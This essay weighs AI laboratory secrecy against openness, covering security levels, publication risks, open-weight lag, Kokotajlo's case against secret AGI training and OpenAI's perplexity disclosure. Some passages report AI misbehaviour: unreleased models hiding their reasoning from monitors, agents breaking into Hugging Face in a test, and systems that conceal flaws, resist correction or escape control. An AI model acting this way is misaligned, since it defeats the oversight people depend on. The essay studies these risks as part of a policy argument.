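Laboratories don't publicly state their security level, according to *Security*, a talk posted online by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that some model weights are still stored on researchers' own computers, though developers will probably move them all into data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers may already meet the lower levels' requirements and could probably start on level 3 now. Level 5 is much further off. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for AI data centres, appeared only in 2026.

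If that estimate is right, recognition has attracted attackers two or three levels above what laboratories can withstand. A company that stops publishing its methods keeps them from people who would have read the paper, such as academics, small developers and some competitors. Not publishing does much less to stop a foreign intelligence service that can recruit an employee. A company worried mainly about hostile states should therefore improve its security before it cuts off outside scientists, or it may lose their criticism while those states still obtain its methods.

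Stronger security also has drawbacks. An insight can be anywhere in a company, so protecting it restricts daily work more than locking up a file of weights would. Under the strictest rules, researchers could not freely discuss their work with colleagues on other projects, which would risk the problems with criticism and status that secrecy caused in smaller groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve this protection.

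### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research would do more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent misuse. They set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress, so their answer is only one part of deciding whether to publish.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A deep scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

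Recognition can move people into or out of this zone. A laboratory that raises enough money to hire leading researchers may begin to discover the same methods on its own, so publication helps it less. A criminal gang that takes up AI for the first time may become just skilled enough to use published code. Rising recognition could therefore strengthen the case for withholding easy-to-use tools while weakening the case for withholding ideas that every major laboratory is about to find.

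Publication helps defenders only if they learn something new from it, have the means to respond, and can easily distribute a good remedy. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

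Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole system of locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had come from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

They think misuse of AI will often be more like the locks, because it tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and no update can change this. Automatic detection helps, but attackers can adapt to it. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news, once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

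They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They wrote this in 2020 with text generators in mind, so their conclusion is weaker evidence about research on training efficiency, which helps good and bad uses alike.

Even their example of a field where disclosure favours defence now looks weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, studied security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. Publishing a fix has always shown attackers where the flaw was. AI can let them exploit it before most users have the update, and with less skill than before.

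Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the common defence of publication that someone else will soon publish the same result. Like Conjecture's appeal to functional decision theory, their advice works only if other laboratories do the same, so it makes more sense for a conference or a regulator, which can set a rule for many laboratories at once.

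Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A laboratory could release a detector before the model it detects, or share a dangerous tool only with trusted scientists. Such tiered disclosure gives defenders a head start, provided the restricted material does not leak.

### How long an advantage lasts

Secrecy about methods is worth less if rivals soon work them out. The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI compared the two using an index that combines many tests of AI capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months,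 or six when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright.

An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers focus on public tests, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

The lag is only a rough bound on how long secrecy protects an advantage. It starts when a company releases a model, which the company may have been using internally for months. It also measures how long open-weight developers take to catch up, and another closed laboratory might do so sooner. And it includes the time followers need to train a model, which they would need even if the leader published everything.

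Training time can make secrecy look more effective than it is. Epoch's essay uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. If followers needed one month to work out a method and three to train with it, they would be four months behind. Publishing the method on the day of release would cut the gap to three months, so secrecy would account for only one month of the delay.

Evidence from cybersecurity is similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step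 attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean the gap had widened.

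AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. If the weights were stolen, this period would end at once. Even a few months are valuable to a hospital or bank that needs to update its software, though they may be of little use to a company that wants a lasting monopoly. The delay helps only if defenders can use the closed models in the meantime, so a company that withholds a model from everyone wastes much of that time.

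Critics of secrecy can point to other cases of quick rediscovery. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several other laboratories produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once someone had shown it was possible.

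Nuclear weapons offer a parallel. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public information, and they had a credible design within three years. Other trained people could therefore work out the engineering secrets that the Atomic Energy Act protected, and the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium probably did more than secrecy to limit the spread of the bomb. Computing power may play a similar role in AI. Epoch doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the computing power, partly because the leading companies can copy their followers too.

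Rivals can also bypass secret methods by training on a leading model's answers. Epoch guesses that such distillation could let a follower achieve what would otherwise take several times as much computing power. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Hiding training methods therefore protects only part of a developer's advantage if it sells unlimited access to its model.

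Rediscovery weakens the case for permanent secrecy more than the case for delaying publication. It is hardly worth isolating researchers from one another to protect a method that rivals will find in two months, but a laboratory loses little by holding back a paper for that long. An unexpected trick might stay secret for years and deserve stronger protection. But developers have to estimate how long a secret will last before they know who else is close to finding it.

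### Whether better security feeds the race

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that securing AI laboratories could make things worse. If anyone could steal a model as soon as it was trained, nobody could profit from training one, so few people would fund the work. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to the second case.

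The post acknowledges a problem with this reasoning. The argument seems to predict that investors would not fund companies whose models could be stolen. Yet investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion, even though, according to the post, states could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies.

One answer is that theft need not destroy the whole value of a model. Suppose a model costs $C$ to develop, is worth $V$ to its developer if nobody steals it, and is worth $v$ if somebody does. If $p$ is the probability of theft, investment pays when

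$$(1-p)V + pv > C$$

If $V$ is 100, $v$ is 20 and $C$ is 50, investors should pay for the model as long as the probability of theft is below 62.5 per cent. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service that doesn't compete for the same customers, $v$ may be close to $V$, in which case even certain theft would not deter investors. Better security would then do little to encourage commercial investment, because investing would already be worthwhile.

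Governments might respond differently, since they care about military advantage and a foreign spy agency can take that away. A state that expected its rivals to steal any model it built would have less reason to rush. The objection is most plausible here, but it would apply mainly to levels 4 and 5, because the lower levels don't stop capable states.

But theft can also make a race more dangerous. According to Bostrom, a leader with close rivals cannot slow down for safety without risking its lead. Stolen weights would erase that lead immediately, so a developer that expected theft would have little reason to slow down. Security makes winning more valuable, but it also gives the leader more time to be careful. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leader would use that time for safety, and outsiders can't easily check a promise to do so.

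*Hot Take* deliberately leaves out misuse, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. It suggests that weak security might discourage companies from creating dangerous capabilities, because they could foresee that someone would misuse them. But developers had not held back in this way by 2026, when closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Once such a model exists, weak security exposes it to criminals at once, while it is much less certain that stronger security would cause extra racing.

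## Secrecy towards the public: scrutiny and concentrated power

A company can guard its model weights and training methods from thieves and still tell the public what its models can do and why it believes they are safe. If it hides that information too, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes, and a small group may gain sole control of a very powerful technology. Neither problem depends on how many rivals have already noticed AI's importance, so the case for telling the public could hold even if the saturation argument failed.

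### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the 2025 essay that also explains his changed view of the race. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he sees a good chance that someone will train one before 2030.

1. Companies typically have a frontier capability for three to nine months before they announce it.
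2. The leaders of an AGI project will want to keep it secret for longer. They will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.
3. They will probably succeed, because AI systems will do much of the research and fewer people will need to know about it.
4. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
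5. This group will probably trust a system that it shouldn't. If the system does turn out to be trustworthy, the group will have unprecedented power.

The figure in the first step is a guess, though OpenAI launched GPT-4 within that range, about seven months after training ended. The third step is more open to dispute. A company has to keep raising money, which is easier with a public success to show investors, and it cannot hide a huge data centre from satellites. But a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. A company can also monitor everything its AI workers write, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting a journalist, none of which it can easily do to human employees.

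Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the White House about the project, even if their motives are selfish. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew about it, and had heard that it must be kept from China, would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

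The fifth step depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In the first, an AI system has a flaw but does nothing to stop people from finding and fixing it. In the second, the flaw leads the system to hide it or resist correction. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few failures of the second kind, and thinks one could be catastrophic once people have given a highly capable system broad access and responsibility.

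Kokotajlo's own example of a small group judging a huge risk is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. But he argues that disputes about AGI will involve fewer calculations and more speculation, because nobody has laws that predict what goals a neural network will learn. Even SpaceX, which can simulate its rockets using well-understood physics, has kept losing them in test flights.

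More reviewers would help if they could spot what insiders miss. Suppose each reviewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it would then be about 3 per cent with 30 reviewers, 26 per cent with 300 and 95 per cent with 3,000. This assumes that reviewers think independently and see the same evidence. Insiders who share an employer and a deadline may be less independent than outsiders, but outsiders usually see less of the evidence.

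The argument about power applies even if the system works perfectly. The people who control it could use it to take over the government, or give in to a smaller temptation. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who have made reckless decisions, fear prosecution if they give up power, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks that even they would be tempted.

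### The Manhattan Project comparison

Kokotajlo's comparison with the Manhattan Project is also about oversight. Soviet spies penetrated the project while most of Congress knew nothing about it. He believes the project's leaders kept it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. On this account, secrecy was more effective against the people who were supposed to oversee the project than against a future adversary.

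The wartime case illustrates well how leaders can use a foreign threat to escape domestic oversight, but the comparison leaves out Germany, the rival the Americans were trying to beat, whose spies learned far less. Telling all of Congress in 1943 could have revealed the secret to Germany too. A company that cites this case to justify secrecy today would therefore need to show that its main rival doesn't already know what it is hiding, and explain why disclosing its safety case, as opposed to its training methods, would help that rival.

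### What Kokotajlo would have companies disclose

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break without anyone noticing. For example, once a company's models reached a set score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability.

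A company would give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to all the models it was still using internally, and would monitor how they used them. It would also publish its safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comments. Employees could criticise it on social media without asking permission.

The weights would stay secret under these proposals. Kokotajlo once thought of openness as a scale from total secrecy to giving away the model, and he now favours something in between. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn certain things sooner, but expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into examining the models and the arguments for their safety.

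In the forum discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one commenter worried about misuse, pointing out that laboratories don't give even academics models without safeguards. Others replied that 10,000 researchers are far easier to watch than the general public. A company could limit how much each researcher used a model, have software look for dangerous requests and have people read about one conversation in a thousand. The commenter agreed that good monitoring was possible. Researchers with monitored access could still pass on what they learned about a model's abilities, so these measures address misuse better than they address competition.

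Kokotajlo admits that the same small, biased group would still make the important decisions. He hopes that more people's views would inform those decisions, and that a group would find it harder to seize power while the rest of society was watching. His proposals would make power more visible without directly taking it from anyone.

### The Weapon of Openness

A much older essay, *The Weapon of Openness* by the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), supports Kokotajlo's claim that closed groups make worse technical decisions. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz defines openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He acknowledges that openness helps adversaries, but argues that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more from it than its opponents do.

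This definition limits what the public needs to know. Voters deciding whether to regulate AI need to know what it can do and how it might fail, but they don't need a copy of the weights. Kantrowitz made a similar exception for the positions of submarines, which he thought it perfectly justifiable to keep secret.

His main argument is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful, but a "cherished" error is one that powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can attack it at conferences and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political struggle inside the organisation, and critics have nowhere else to take it. This matters most when a project attempts a large advance, because nobody can plan one without making serious mistakes.

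People at an AI company can easily become attached to a mistaken belief that a new model is safe. Executives may have promised the model to investors, and researchers may have spent a year on the method that is supposed to control it. The mistake is also harder to correct because, as Bostrom points out, developers get plenty of feedback about capability but little about safety. A product that doesn't work soon embarrasses its makers, but a false belief about safety may last until there is an accident.

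Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy corrupts organisations gradually, as employees see colleagues abuse it safely and profitably and then copy them. An American executive order of 1982 forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and he read this list as a guide to how people abuse secrecy. Because the corruption takes time, a new organisation that recruits honest people in an emergency can keep secrets for a while without much harm. He believed the United States would have done much worse in the Second World War if it had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system.

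Kantrowitz's remedy was to fund open research alongside secret programmes and keep the two separate. He applied this to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which could fail if an attacker's decoys looked just like warheads. He thought the United States should keep its decoy designs secret but let independent scientists study whether any defence could tell decoys from warheads. The public could then judge the plan without having to choose between officials who cited secret evidence for opposite conclusions. An AI equivalent would be public research, on models other than the most secret ones, into whether anyone can reliably detect deception in a model.

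Critics point out that Kantrowitz gives few examples and cites little evidence. Private companies routinely develop successful products in secret. The National Security Agency, America's codebreaking agency, probably knew about an important method of attacking ciphers years before academics published it. The agency and many defence contractors have done secret work for decades without obviously getting worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of steadily spreading corruption. Secrecy may instead do a roughly constant amount of harm, which its benefits sometimes outweigh.

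These examples weaken the claim that secrecy ruins organisations more than they weaken the claim that it protects cherished errors. A company that makes a bad product in secret finds out when customers refuse to buy it, but a company that uses an unsafe AI system internally has no customers to alert it to the problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal deployment produces none of the signals that a public release does, including user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors.

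The essay's argument has another drawback for people who fear an AI race. Kantrowitz valued openness because it would speed up military technology, and openness about AI methods could also speed up AI. Publishing a safety case carries less of this risk, because it lets outsiders find errors in the safety reasoning while revealing less about how to build a stronger model.

### What researchers expect companies to do

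For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could help to build frontier models. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. Of the 20 with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected companies to release them, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

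The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned limited computing power, which a company has to divide between serving customers and running its own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 worth of computing power might do research worth a million dollars in salaries. Neither reason concerns protecting the public, and either could lead companies to keep their best models internal even if nobody in them wanted to escape scrutiny.

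The main reason to expect release was the need for money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought researchers overrate the chance of secrecy, since laboratories must keep showing investors growing revenue. Some participants suggested a compromise in which companies sell weaker models and keep the strongest for themselves. Customers would then see steady progress without knowing how far ahead the internal models were.

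Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This higher figure is for a broader question, since someone can expect more internal use without expecting companies to withhold every such model. Participants generally used "internal" to mean hidden from the public, though not necessarily from government agencies, which fits Kokotajlo's prediction that some officials would know.

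These interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common their views are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and an AI model sorted the answers into the categories that produced the headline figures. The participants were also predicting decisions that companies had not yet had to make.

### The debate over unreleased models

By late 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly arguing about that decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, while others thought companies should stop training new models altogether.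 According to the report, the models had been hard to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

Mills relied on more than two dozen sources and named none. This is understandable because employees who discuss unreleased models may risk their jobs, but it prevents readers from judging how senior the sources were or how many of their colleagues agreed. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the debates took place. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

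Anthropic points out in its reply that withholding a model for safety keeps it away from criminals, but the company's own staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that internal systems may operate with less oversight and weaker safeguards than released ones. It describes two possible results: an AI system could escape human control, or a small group could use one to overthrow an elected government.

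Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option from the Axios report, in which companies give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This could spread some of a powerful model's benefits without making all of its abilities available. But a scientist who can use a model only to prove theorems cannot check how it behaves when it runs the company's own experiments, so this access is a poor substitute for what Kokotajlo proposed.

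If the report is accurate, people inside the companies disagreed about whether their models could be controlled, and the public learned of the dispute through anonymous leaks, without learning what evidence each side had. A published safety case with open criticism from employees would have given outside scientists something to examine.

### Panic and state control

Disclosure could frighten people into demanding bad rules, or cause financial trouble for a company that had behaved responsibly. The reaction to the Axios report was milder. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes calls for congressional oversight and a few for the companies to pull the plug. Anthropic's shares fell below their recent IPO price. A week later they rose more than 10 per cent, on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that he was delaying a new model to improve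 its safety. Share prices respond to many things, and people might react very differently to proof that a company had built AGI.

An institution that hides a danger can also lose the trust it needs in a crisis. *Security Classification of Information*, a work on American official secrecy, concludes that needless secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to damage the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility with the public. Officials who fear panic therefore have more reason to release the news with context and advice than to stay silent, since people are likely to be angrier if they learn later that officials knew.

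The danger of state control is harder to answer. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that if developers told the president the truth about a superhuman AI, the government would take it over. If they told the public and tried to set the AI's goals democratically, the commenter expected that the government would subvert the process or that the process would produce a nearly random result. The commenter thought that no existing method could faithfully combine the preferences of millions of people, so power would go either to a small group or to chance unless AI development stopped.

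Another commenter suggested pausing AI until someone had found a better method and written it into law. The first commenter replied that governments already ignore many governance ideas that seem good in theory.

This objection is much stronger against the hope that openness will give everyone a say in an AI system's goals than as a defence of secrecy. Kokotajlo expects the White House to know about the project anyway. If so, telling the public would alert courts, legislators, journalists and voters, who might resist if the president, who already knew, tried to seize the technology. A company that had kept its work secret even from the White House would have more to lose from disclosure, but it would be relying entirely on its own leaders' restraint.

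### Whether expert regulators are enough

A government could require companies to tell regulators and vetted evaluators everything while telling the public very little. Experts can understand a safety case better than most voters, and sharing information with a few hundred people who have security clearances is less likely to inform a rival than publishing it online. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei argued on 30 November for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and letting the government halt the development of models that are too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, which would give evaluators time to examine the latest models first.

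These powers would deal with much of the scrutiny problem if there were enough evaluators and they could publish their disagreements. The powers would do less about concentrated power. If the danger is that executives and officials will protect each other, as Kokotajlo fears, an agency that answers to those officials is a weak safeguard. The Atomic Energy Commission was an expert body with access to the secret data, and it still kept needless secrets about fallout. Regulators can also cling to their mistakes, particularly after they have approved a model.

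Vetting also gives someone the power to choose the experts. One critic of Kokotajlo's proposals warned that a group with privileged access to powerful models would select its own successors, and might choose people who shared its views on contested ethical questions. Publishing the safety case, the evaluators' conclusions and any dissent would make this kind of selection easier to notice. The most dangerous details, such as how to make a biological weapon, could stay with the experts.

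### Whether an informed public can act

People may learn about a danger and still be unable to do anything about it. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions but could not compel it to answer. Only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring the heads of AI companies to testify under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

The November elections changed that. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will have the power to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though some of these voters may have cared only about data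 centres. Public concern also doesn't determine how Congress will use its powers. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

Lawmakers can also respond quickly to a disclosure without addressing what it revealed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

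Recognition nevertheless makes disclosure more useful than it was in 2019, when few voters or legislators would have known what to do with a warning about a language model. A warning now reaches politicians who expect to win votes by acting on it. After the Axios report, for instance, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm. Recognition therefore raises $b$, the benefit of disclosure in the formula for the saturation argument. The benefit from scientific scrutiny depends much less on recognition, because a researcher can find a flaw in a safety case even if no voter has heard of the company.

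Early disclosure matters more when institutions are slow. Suppose Congress needs eight months to pass a rule after learning of a capability. If a company waits nine months to announce the capability, Congress passes the rule 17 months after it was developed, instead of the eight months possible with immediate disclosure. Even eight months may be too long if the company is already using the capability to build its next model, so legislators would need to give someone the power to intervene before they knew exactly what they were regulating.

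## What AI laboratories now disclose and withhold

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements that frontier laboratories usually keep as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for how well the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards predict text. Although competitors would learn from the scores, Pachocki published them because he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures, and he wanted a number that every company could track.

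### What log-perplexity measures

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, to draw out particular abilities.

Log-perplexity scores the result of pretraining. Researchers show the model some text that they kept out of its training data, and record how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, then

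$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The table converts OpenAI's scores into typical probabilities, assuming the company used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki links to the score |
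|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Not yet known |

The improvement from 37 to 47 per cent applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, the model that scored 0.76 gives the correct text about $e^{23}$ (roughly 10 billion) times as much probability as GPT-3.5 does.

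Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative" abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models at that level to be better at recognising when someone is testing them.

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when the 0.76 model began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar series of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

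He therefore proposed that companies agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Companies would later set further limits in the same way. PYMNTS, a business news site, pointed out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

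### Problems with using it as a limit

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity on that word is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its log-perplexity is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The second model appears far better, even though both predicted the word equally well.

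Microsoft could avoid this problem because it divides text the same way as OpenAI, which also let it use the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman's suggestion that laboratories could instead report bits per byte, which is the information needed to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. This measure doesn't depend on the choice of tokens. Both models in the example need two bits to encode the word.

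The test is a snapshot of OpenAI's code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge progress in pretraining. A rival's model trained on a different mixture of text might do badly on this test but match OpenAI's models on others. A common limit would need a test that every company accepted and none could train on.

Companies could also respect a perplexity limit and still make their models more powerful by putting their effort into reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's curve, although almost three years separate them. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and to models that reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its score.

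The curve drops steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord feared the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

He also mentions a concern that the scores may not account for OpenAI's switch, with GPT-4o, to a new way of dividing text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the curve would understate progress just after GPT-4. But the switch came long before the steep drop, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

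The lowest possible score is also unknown. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only about a sixth if the minimum is 0.3. Companies negotiating a limit of 0.68 would not know how large an improvement they were permitting.

Mowshowitz also questions whether lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. He still considers the measure highly useful, and thinks comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones would be enough at first.

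### What OpenAI gave away

Rivals learn from OpenAI's scores that large gains from pretraining were still possible in 2026. A company that had moved money into reasoning techniques after years of slow progress in pretraining would have a reason to move some of it back. It would still have to find the method, because the scores do not show how to train a better model. Most rivals also cannot compare their models precisely with OpenAI's, because they lack its test.

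The benefit to coordination was modest. Companies gained a possible measure, perplexity, and Microsoft also disclosed its score. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit, and hoped other companies would follow. However, Microsoft's score put it behind OpenAI's best models, so the disclosure gave away little that could help the leader, and no company had to slow down.

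Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained similar figures, though he had no inside information. He argued that OpenAI's release showed such figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive. This doesn't follow, because OpenAI said that publishing had a downside and that the benefit outweighed it. The downside may also differ between companies, since one with poor scores has more to lose.

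Anthropic may have had a legal reason to stay silent. It had recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz noted that restrictions on what it could say would last until 14 December. If it published a new figure, investors might also ask in court why the figure was missing from its S-1, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. Investors' enthusiasm for AI made the sale possible, so public recognition can remove old reasons for secrecy but also create new ones.

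### Results, restrictions and incidents

OpenAI also discloses what its unreleased models have achieved. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. In September, OpenAI claimed to have used the same model to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

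The manuscripts gave mathematicians new results and showed rivals and investors that an AI model could produce them. OpenAI withheld the model and the training method. Mathematicians can check a Lean proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from a collection of successes how often the model failed.

OpenAI may have wanted to advance mathematics, but the release was also good publicity. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* had already cited the Navier–Stokes solution as the best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier.

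When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

Fear of misuse is the most plausible motive for the restriction, because OpenAI loses sales to anyone who would pay for those features. OpenAI also planned to widen access gradually, which could give defenders time to prepare. But calling a product too dangerous to sell also makes it sound impressive, and critics had suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity this way with GPT-2.

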